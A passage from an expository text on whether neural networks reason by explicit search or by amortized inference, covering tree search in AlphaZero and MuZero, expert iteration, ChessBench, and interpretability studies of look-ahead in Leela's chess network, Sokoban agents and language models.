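The result also complicates the boundary claim, because two Hex players can be equally strong even though one relies mostly on training and the other mostly on search. If reasoning begins with search, we cannot tell from playing strength alone whether a player reasons. However, Jones's boards are small enough for trained players to reach perfect or nearly perfect play, so the rate may differ for chess or Go.

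### Borderline cases

Several common methods have only some of the five parts. Best-of-n sampling, which developers often use with language models, draws n complete answers from a policy, scores them all and returns the best. Its memory needs to hold only the best answer so far, and its rule for where to look next is always to draw another sample. It is still explicit search because it generates candidates for the case at hand, evaluates them and chooses one. A generator and an evaluator are therefore enough for explicit search, and the other parts can be minimal.

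Sampling without a real selection rule can find a promising move sooner than tree search. In the example with A and B, random draws from the policy would need 10 attempts on average to produce B, while the tree search needed 18. If B's prior were only 0.01, random draws would need 100 attempts on average, while the tree search would run 581 simulations on A before trying B. The selection rule is more useful once B has been found, because it lets the program concentrate on checking whether B's high value holds up against the opponent's best replies. Best-of-n can't do this because each new sample starts from the beginning.

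Beam search builds an output such as a sentence word by word and keeps only the k most probable beginnings at each step. Suppose a language model gives one first word a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.4, and gives another first word 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Always taking the most probable next word leads to a phrase with probability 0.24, while a beam of two finds the other phrase, with probability 0.36. Beam search has a memory and a rule for extending it, but it evaluates candidates only by the policy's own probability. It can therefore find a phrase that is more probable than its first word suggested, but it can't detect that a probable phrase is wrong. For the two moves above, it would return A however wide the beam, but could return B if a verifier scored the beginnings.

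*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* lists the one-step players in the chess comparison as playing without search. Under the definition used here, they do search, one move deep, because they generate the legal moves, use the rules to construct the resulting positions, and compare the values. They don't need a selection rule, since they evaluate every move exactly once. The paper's own chess network, which scores each legal move directly, is closer to the boundary between amortized inference and explicit search. The program never constructs the next position, so any model of consequences would have to be inside the network.

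This difference had little effect on strength. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* also compares small networks of both types, each trained on 40 million examples. The networks that scored next positions finished 12 Elo points ahead of those that scored moves, which is within the margin of error. A third type, trained only to name Stockfish's best move, finished about 250 points behind both. The researchers attribute that gap mainly to the training data rather than to the comparison of candidates, because the best move on its own contains less information to learn from than a value does.

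Blind enumeration has no learned parts. Someone who tries all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock has a way to generate candidates, a reliable check and a record of how far they have got. This is search, and it will open the lock. If reasoning required only search and checking, this would count as reasoning, so a defender of the boundary claim probably has to add some condition on how the candidates are chosen. Enumeration is also impractical for most problems. In a game with about 30 legal moves per position, ten moves (five by each side) can lead to about 590 trillion final positions. A program that examined 70 million a second would need more than three months.

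### Where search pays and where it fails

A learned policy can reduce a problem with too many options to one with few enough to search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that in 2017 Stockfish searched 70 million chess positions a second, while AlphaZero searched 80,000. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, along with many hand-written rules for what else to skip. AlphaZero's policy was much more selective. In a 100-game match with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The risk is that a policy leaves out the right option, as with the move whose prior was 0.01. During its training games, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the current position so that the search might try any move.

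The number of candidates a program can check also depends on how long each check takes. Leela ran 400 simulations in about a tenth of a second. A chemist who needs a week in the laboratory to test each design can't search this way and has to rely far more on a good first guess.

A search with a bad evaluator can be worse than no search. Suppose that B's true value is 0.1, below A's 0.2, but the network still returns 0.8 for every position beneath B. The visit counts would still be 17 and 83 and the divergence still 2.1 bits, but the program would have given up the better move. Nothing in the search would reveal the mistake. The pawn ending in which Leela took 2,700 simulations to return to its policy's first choice is a real example.

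The damage from such errors depends on how the program combines values. Alpha-beta search assumes that each side picks its best option, so a single value decides the result. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues note that this carries the largest errors up the tree, whereas the averages in Monte Carlo tree search tend to cancel them. If 100 positions are all worth 0, and an evaluator's errors are independent and typically about 0.1 in size, the average of its 100 estimates will usually be within about 0.01 of the truth, but the highest will be around 0.25. Averaging does not remove an error that all the positions share, and it is not the better method in every program. Older chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search without a neural network were much weaker than those that used alpha-beta search.

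The remaining weak point is the model that predicts the consequences of each move. In board games, the rules supply an exact model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with a learned one. The paper's program, MuZero, learns a function that takes a hidden state (a set of numbers representing the position) and a move, and returns the next hidden state and any reward. MuZero can look up the legal moves in the actual position, but inside the search tree it isn't told which moves are legal or when the game is over.

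In Go, MuZero's search with a learned model matched the performance of search with the exact rules, even with ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. Across 57 Atari video games, however, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, "perhaps because of greater model inaccuracy". There may also have been less left to gain, since MuZero's policy already played these games well without search. Having few options to search was not enough to make more search help much, since an Atari game offers at most 18 actions, far fewer than Go.

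Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero networks on five games and added a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the pictures showed that the search placed stones on occupied points and continued play after the game had ended. In one line of play, White completed a row after Black had already won. The network's value estimate still favoured Black, and its estimates generally stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so these illegal continuations did little harm. In the Atari games, the pictures were worse even before the program looked ahead. The ball was missing in Breakout, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred.

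Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations. More search improved play in Gomoku and in Go on a small board, but made no difference in Pong, which the program had already mastered. Play got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors accumulate along the deeper lines. The networks had learned to predict only five steps at a time, and a longer search relies on longer predictions. If each predicted step were right 99% of the time, all five steps would be right 95% of the time, but all fifty steps only 61%. In the earlier Atari results, scores declined only slightly with very long searches, so the size of the decline seems to depend on the network and its training.

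*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compares search using the learned model with search using the true one. In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, search with the learned model outperformed the policy alone when given enough simulations. In Breakout, more simulations improved the search, but it never outperformed the policy. The learned model also tended to evaluate a sequence of actions less accurately the less likely the policy was to choose it. A learned model is therefore least reliable for the unlikely candidates, such as move B, that make search worth doing.

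## Training a network to imitate search

When a search corrects a policy's mistake, the correction applies to only one move in one game. The network doesn't change, so the program has to repeat the search when the same position comes up again. Expert iteration, the algorithm Anthony and colleagues designed for Hex, makes the correction last by training the network on what the search found.

The algorithm alternates between an expert, which is a tree search, and an apprentice, which is a neural network. One round goes as follows.

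1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict these preferences from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's searches in the next round.

A round can improve the apprentice by roughly as much as the expert outperforms it, but the new apprentice may improve less if it copies the expert imperfectly.

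### AlphaZero's loss

The developers of AlphaGo Zero arrived at the same loop independently, and AlphaZero uses it too. For each position from AlphaZero's games against itself, let p be the network's policy and v its value. Let π be the share of visits that the search gave each move, and z the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues adjust the network's weights θ to minimize

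l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's value estimate towards the game's actual result. The second term, −Σ_a π(a) log p(a), is smallest when the policy p equals the visit shares π. The third penalizes large weights to prevent overfitting, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Only the second term trains the network to imitate the search directly, but the first also depends on search, because search chose the moves that led to the result.

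The earlier example with moves A and B shows what one round of training does. The policy gave A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, but after 100 simulations A had 17 visits and B had 83. The second term is 1.93 nats, and it falls to 0.46 if the network learns to output 0.17 and 0.83. The difference, 1.47 nats, is the 2.1 bits by which the search had changed the policy. After this training, the program plays B in this position without searching. If it searches anyway and the values are the same as before, it visits B on the first simulation instead of the eighteenth and gives it 98 of 100 visits. Another round of training would then push the policy towards 0.98 for B.

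### A network that matched its teacher at Hex

Anthony and colleagues first tested the imitation step by itself. Their expert was a plain Monte Carlo tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move and no neural network, and evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. They trained one network to predict only the move that the search chose, and another to predict the share of visits for every move. After 100,000 examples, the two networks were about equally bad at predicting the expert's choice, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search visits them about equally often, so confusing them adds little to the network's training loss, and the network can be more accurate where the choice matters.

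The researchers next used the network itself to generate positions, so that the training examples resembled those it would meet in play. Training on another 300,000 searched positions added 120 Elo points. The resulting network won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had learned from, which is too close to half to show that it was better. However, it needed only one forward pass per move, while the search needed 10,000 simulations. The first version had disagreed with the search on almost half of the positions, so the final network probably didn't always give the same answers as the search, even though it played about as well.

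A search guided by this network beat the plain search in 97% of games. Running the network halved the search's speed, but this matters little, because a plain search with twice as many simulations wins only 56% of games against the original.

Repeating the loop compounds these gains. In the longer training runs, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts, so a network playing without search became stronger than the searches that had trained earlier networks. The final program, which did search, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when each side had 10,000 iterations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009.

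### ChessBench

In expert iteration, the teacher improves along with the network it trains. Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues kept the teacher fixed in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which makes it easier to see how much of a strong search one network can learn. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

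The largest network is a transformer, the type used in language models, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It takes a position and a move and outputs a probability for each of 128 intervals in which Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances might fall. The program plays the legal move with the highest expected value.

This network was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against engines, and it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2711 in the engine tournament. At that gap, the network would score about one point in every twelve games against Stockfish, though it needs only 57 milliseconds per move, compared with Stockfish's 1.5 seconds.

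Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network's results against humans and bots differ. Humans resign lost positions that bots would play on, the two groups rarely play each other and so may have incompatible ratings, and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who examined the games found that a single blunder decided most of the games the network lost to bots. *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids the label "grandmaster" for such networks, since their games against humans have been almost entirely online blitz and nobody has tested them in slow games.

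The network can't have achieved these results just by storing Stockfish's evaluations. Of the ordinary test positions, 14.7% also occur in the training data, mostly positions from the first few moves. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzles do, or about 133. Even if the network solved all of those from memory, it must have solved some 9,400 others another way. But these figures count only exact matches, so they don't show how much the network relies on similar positions.

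Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a small network while keeping the number of parameters constant. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. Depth may help because each layer can carry out another step of a repeated calculation, as a search would. This would fit the large improvement from 4 to 8 layers, but it wouldn't explain why 4 layers did worse than 2. Depth might also help for reasons unrelated to looking ahead, and we can't tell which explanation is right from playing strength alone.

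More search by the teacher did not help the small network either. When Stockfish had ten times as long for each evaluation, the network trained on its evaluations solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% before. The limit at this size seems to be how much the network can learn.

### Won games it could not finish

The ChessBench player sometimes reached a completely winning position and then failed to win. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate, and the researchers converted every such report into a winning chance of 100%. The network therefore learned to rate a mate in three and a mate in five the same. It also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and keep switching until it drew or made a mistake.

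When the network gives each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program checks this with the Stockfish engine and plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. The ratings of a player "without search" therefore partly reflect search in games that are already won. The program also checks one move ahead for a threefold repetition, which is a draw, because the network's input is only the current position.

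A search that finds a forced mate produces a line of play as well as a value, but the training data here kept only the value. The network's failure to finish the game is partly a fault of the labels, since including the distance to mate would have distinguished the two plans. The failure doesn't prove that a network can't learn to finish a game.

### When comparing moves counts as search

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe picking the legal move with the best evaluation as "emulating a search of depth 1". *Beyond Search-Imitation* likewise describes the ChessBench player as looking up values one move ahead. Both descriptions fit the definition of explicit search used so far.

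But a program that plays a policy's most probable move also compares scores for all the moves. The main difference is that it gets the scores from one forward pass instead of about thirty. Comparing scores is therefore a weak criterion for separating reasoning from recall. A tree search also revises its first scores.

Comparing all legal moves is also less important for strength than ChessBench alone would suggest. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on games Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. Using one forward pass for each move it played, the network rated 2374 on a scale that puts the largest ChessBench network at 2299. The margins of error are about 37 points on each side, but an earlier version of the design had also come out ahead by 48 points in a match of 1,000 games. The new network used 7.6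 billion arithmetic operations per move, a fifty-sixth of what the ChessBench player uses. Letting it compare all legal moves raised its rating to 2466.

Much of this improvement comes from an architecture that treats each square as a separate input and adapts to the way pieces move. The gap between a ChessBench network and its teacher is therefore a poor measure of how much of a search a network could learn to imitate. Ratings also depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), which measures strength against a weakened Stockfish, rates the largest ChessBench network at 2505 and one half its size at 2584, although the larger one did better in the original tournament.

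### The limits of copying a search

A program that plays without search needs one good move, but visit shares also reflect the search's exploration of other moves. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Szymon Miłosz and colleagues also point out that the training positions come from games between players that search, while a network on its own will get into different positions. They therefore trained Leela's Chessformer further on the results of games it played against itself without search. The gains were small. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the strongest version in their tournament gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8.

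In 71% of the puzzles the original network got wrong, the correct move was its second choice. Further training recovered some of these moves, but none that the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. This is a weakness of learning from one's own attempts, since a move the program never tries can't earn a reward.

The network's accuracy on forced mates falls as the solution gets longer. Before further training, it solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer solutions need more correct moves, each from a new forward pass. Since a correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four, dividing each figure by the one before it gives a rough success rate for the first move alone. That rate falls from 99.9% for a mate in one to about 75% for a mate in five. A full search of the possible replies would find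 every such mate given enough time.

Training on puzzles alone raised the network's puzzle accuracy to 96.8% but lowered its rating in games by about 258 Elo points. A network can get better at positions with a single solution without becoming a stronger player, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of how completely it has learned to imitate search.

### Unfamiliar boards

A network that has learned something general from search should still be useful on boards unlike any in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests this with a 270-million-parameter network trained on ChessBench to predict Stockfish's best move in one forward pass. The training data excluded about 2.5 million positions with pieces that a player can get only by promoting a pawn, such as a third queen. The network could output illegal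 moves, so it had to learn the rules from examples.

They then tested the network on several kinds of board. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The most extreme boards have only two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

| Boards | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
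| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network mostly makes legal moves, even in positions unlike those it trained on. With fifteen knights on the board, far more than in any training game, nine in ten of its moves are legal. On the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, and each moved a pinned piece, which exposed its own king. Recognizing that such a move is illegal requires considering what the opponent could capture next. The network avoided this mistake in 338 of the 342 cases with a pinned piece.

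Move quality drops much further. Between ordinary game positions and those with extra pieces, agreement with Stockfish's first choice falls from 56.3% to 30.5%, and the share of moves in the top ten falls by more than half. Results for starting positions and boards with many knights are harder to interpret. A starting position often has several good moves, so the network can miss Stockfish's first choice and still play well. It also has only about 20 legal moves, so a random legal move would be in the top ten about half the time. On boards with many knights, White is so far ahead that moves outside the top ten may also win. Performance on puzzles barely drops, with the network completely solving 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones.

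In full games, the effect of an unfamiliar start depended on the opponent. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played both humans and bots, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that Stockfish plays equally well from any start because it searches, whereas humans, much like the network, lose the benefit of memorized openings and familiar patterns. Ruoss and colleagues had found that their smallest network's rating against bots fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960.

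The network did worst at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture every White piece. It finished last, but still won 76 of 250 games as Black, even though it wasn't trained on that goal. Its rating of 1550 was average for Lichess, so stronger networks might cope better with such changes. These results don't fit a lookup table, which would have no entry for any of the new boards, or a complete copy of Stockfish's search, which would still work on a board with three queens.

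### Learning while solving one problem

In the systems described so far, training ends before the program has to give an answer. Other systems keep training after they receive the problem, which makes it hard to say whether they use amortized inference or search.

Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, replaced the search tree in Hex with changes to the network. At the start of a game, the program makes a temporary copy of its policy. Before each move, it uses this copy to play out hundreds of short continuations from the current position, and the value function scores where each one ends. If a continuation visits positions s₁, …, s_t, plays moves a₁, …, a_t and ends in position s_L, the program changes the weights θ of the copy by

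θ ← θ + α V(s_L) Σ_i ∇_θ log π(a_i | s_i)

where α is the learning rate. When V(s_L) is positive, the moves of that continuation become more probable, and when it is negative, they become less so. To save time, the program changes only the last part of the network. It chooses the first move of each continuation with the same selection rule as AlphaZero and keeps a count for those moves.

With the learning rate set to zero, the method becomes an ordinary search by repeated simulation, so the contribution of learning is easy to measure. With 800 simulations per move, learning added about 65 Elo points on average over six networks. Tree search was only about 20 points stronger than the method with learning.

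The program still searches, since it generates continuations, scores them and chooses a move. But it keeps much of what it learns in weights that apply to every position, including ones it hasn't visited. A search tree has a separate entry for each position, and Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues describe it as a table of values. In this respect the tree is closer to a lookup table than the network is, which complicates the view that the network is the part that recalls.

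AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), applies learning at answer time to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At each point, the program receives what has been established and what remains to be proved, and proposes the next step as text. Lean carries out the step if it is valid. Each step reduces the reward by one point, which favours short proofs.

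AlphaProof's main training uses millions of problems that its developers translated into Lean automatically. For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues add a second stage in which the system generates millions of variants of the problem and learns from them. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal.

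The distribution D in the amortized objective covers mathematics broadly during AlphaProof's main training, but only variants of one problem in the second stage. If D shrank to that problem alone, the objective would describe direct optimization for a single case. A developer can thus move gradually from amortized inference to solving one case directly by narrowing D, without changing the learning rule. AlphaProof's second stage lies between the two, since what it learns from a variant is useful only if it carries over to the original problem.

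### The same move in two generations

Expert iteration creates a problem for the boundary claim even without learning at answer time. In the example with A and B, the first program needs 35 simulations before it prefers B, while the trained program plays B at once. On the boundary claim, the first program reasons its way to B and the trained program recalls it. This is fair if the position was in the training data. But in a new position, the trained program has no earlier answer to recall, and it may still immediately play a move that its predecessor would have found only by searching.

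A defender of the claim could say that the program recalls a pattern, but then "recall" covers any use of what training has left in the weights, including every evaluation inside a tree search, and it no longer separates the two programs. A version that is easier to defend is that search helps when the learned function is wrong, because it can try moves that the policy underrates. Experiments can test this, and the tests on unfamiliar boards suggest that it matters most away from the training data. But this version concerns how reliably a system handles unfamiliar problems, which is a matter of degree, and it gives no reason to call every instant move recall.

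## Look-ahead found inside a single forward pass

A trained program can instantly play a move that its predecessor could find only by searching. Its network may have learned which features of a position usually accompany a good move, or its layers may work out part of what would happen next. To find out which, researchers have examined the numbers that networks compute before producing an answer.

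In the queen ending from the opening example, a network looks ahead if it represents, say, that the white king goes to a8 after the check on g1 and that Black then checks on a1. To search, it would also need to represent a second line, in which Black checks on a1 immediately and White blocks on a6, and compare the two outcomes. Even this comparison may not determine the move, because other parts of the network also affect the output. An experiment can therefore find look-ahead without search, or a comparison that has little influence on the move.

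### Patching, ablation and probing

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. In activation patching, researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it. They then rerun the network on the original position, but replace a few activations with those from the altered one. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations held information that the output depends on.

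Attention ablation applies to transformers, whose layers pass information between tokens or, in Leela's case, between squares of the board. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has a table of weights that sets how much information each square takes from every other. Researchers set some of these weights to zero, which cuts those connections, and measure the effect on the output.

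Probing means training a small, separate model to predict something, such as a later move, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. The probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers often train a second probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

### One line of play in Leela's network

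Erik Jenner and colleagues applied all three methods to Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers. It processes each square of the board the way a language model processes a token, so the researchers could look for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve them. They also removed those that the stronger network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The paper counts each player's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

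For the patching experiments, Jenner and colleagues altered each position in a way that changed the stronger network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The first move's landing square and the altered square also matter, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, patching even the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

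In later layers, the first move's landing square matters most. A head in layer 12 seems to carry the information there from the third move's square. Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, the rook heads could pass on what a rook on h4 would attack. Blocking information from the third move's square in the heads for that type of piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

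This is good evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one. It doesn't show how often the network does this, because the researchers selected positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues state that they studied one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, which they would call search.

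### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied both questions in the same network. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The evidence is much weaker for the seventh move, though a probe still did better on this network than on a random one. Counting both sides' moves, the seventh is the player's own fourth, which seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

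The head in layer 12 also carries information back from later moves, but mainly for certain sequences. It responds most when the opponent captures a piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, whether this happens at the start of the line or two moves later. The network has therefore learned something more general than a fixed rule about the third move, but Cruz says the results can't show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

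To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Part of this increase occurs because the probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. But the result still suggests that the score of each first move depends on the later moves in its own line.

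When both lines followed the capture pattern, the head carried information along each one separately, with no sign of exchange between them. The evidence was less clear in positions with several checkmates. This looks like two look-aheads running in parallel, whose scores affect each other only when the network turns them into probabilities. It could be called a very small search, but a tree search also uses what it finds in one line to adjust how much it searches another.

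### When the right move loses out

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether this look-ahead determines Leela's move. They used the logit lens, which leaves out the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and feeds the result to the network's output stage. This gives a separate policy for each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the first choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles.

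They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the correct first move. This made it likely that the network could handle the rest of the winning line.

The correct move might have appeared in an intermediate layer by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. In one mate in two, the cut reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.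 The look-ahead raised the probability of the correct move, but not enough to make it the network's top move.

The override happens late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still on top after the last attention step, just before the network's final feed-forward step. The solution to a forgotten puzzle involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, while the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. To measure this tendency, the researchers used an old version of Stockfish that has hand-written scores for features such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favour attacking moves, and the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and limit the opponent's threats.

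To test causation, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations near the end. The numbers, computed from ordinary positions rather than puzzles, were chosen to weaken the network's preference for limiting the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than bring back moves the network had already found. A preference for safe play explains many of the overrides, but the paper doesn't describe exactly how the network implements that preference.

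When the researchers ran Leela's usual training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training objective would have favoured the solution in these positions. They think such positions probably never came up in training. The late layers are very useful on ordinary positions. The last layer, where most of the overrides happen, raises the network's playing strength from 1,670 to 2,268 Elo.

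The forgotten puzzles show that a network can find the winning line by look-ahead and still play a different move. Assuming that look-ahead determines the move would lead to wrong predictions on these puzzles, and someone who saw only the moves would wrongly conclude that the network had missed the winning line. Look-ahead is one of many influences on a network's move, and the others can outweigh it.

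In a tree search, a rule guarantees that the look-ahead decides the choice, since the program plays the most visited move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value function rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. A program that compared the values of just these two positions would therefore almost always have chosen correctly. In these puzzles, explicit search adds little foresight that the network lacks, and mainly makes the comparison decide the move.

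### Plans in a box-pushing game

The most detailed account of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without a model of the game or a search procedure. The network solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

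The network runs three layers three times before each move, or nine layers in sequence, and keeps its activations for the next move. A plan can therefore develop over several moves, which is impossible in a network that starts afresh each time. Guez and colleagues tested whether extra computation helps by making the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept processing the unchanged board. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

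Guez and colleagues judged planning by such behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, which is close to asking whether the boundary claim holds for distilled search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead looked inside a network of the same design. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

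Bush and colleagues' probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the agent had five extra steps before its first move. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to represent the short route as unused. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels when the change targeted its own path, and in 56% to 81% when it targeted a box's path. Random changes of similar size had this effect in at most about a third of levels. So the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it also evaluates them consists mostly of examples, such as one where the network abandons a direct route that turns out to be blocked.

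In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished more sharply between a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, and search, which is choosing among several plans by their predicted outcomes. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, which shows that the network has a plan. They found no sign that the network compares the values of different plans, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search.

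They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than during other steps at the same stage. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, and it solved 4.7% more levels. The agent had apparently learned during training to give itself more time to compute. Waiting longer than 16 steps made the results slightly worse.

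*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced how the network's weights build a plan. Some groups of activations form maps of the board, each for one direction of movement. The network extends a route across these maps square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

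The network has several candidates, a way of rejecting those that don't work, and a mechanism for choosing among the rest. That meets the definition of search, though the evaluation is crude. The network doesn't compare route lengths, and it usually picks a shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. In one example with two equally good routes, both appear while the network is computing its first move, but it settles on one only while computing the second, so even this simple choice took more than nine layers.

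The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. But all of them share a design that lays out activations like the Sokoban board, which certainly makes this kind of search easier to find and probably makes it easier to learn.

### Planned words in language models

A language model outputs one token per forward pass, so a plan for a later word has to form before the model writes the words in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before it began the second line. It then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers changed the representation, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

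In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning by these two effects. The model's representation of a planned word must cause it to produce that word later and must also shape the text before it. Representing "Austin" may lead a model to complete a sentence about the capital of Texas with that name, but the model doesn't need the name to write "is" first. A better test is "Someone who handles financial records is", because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it, "accountant".

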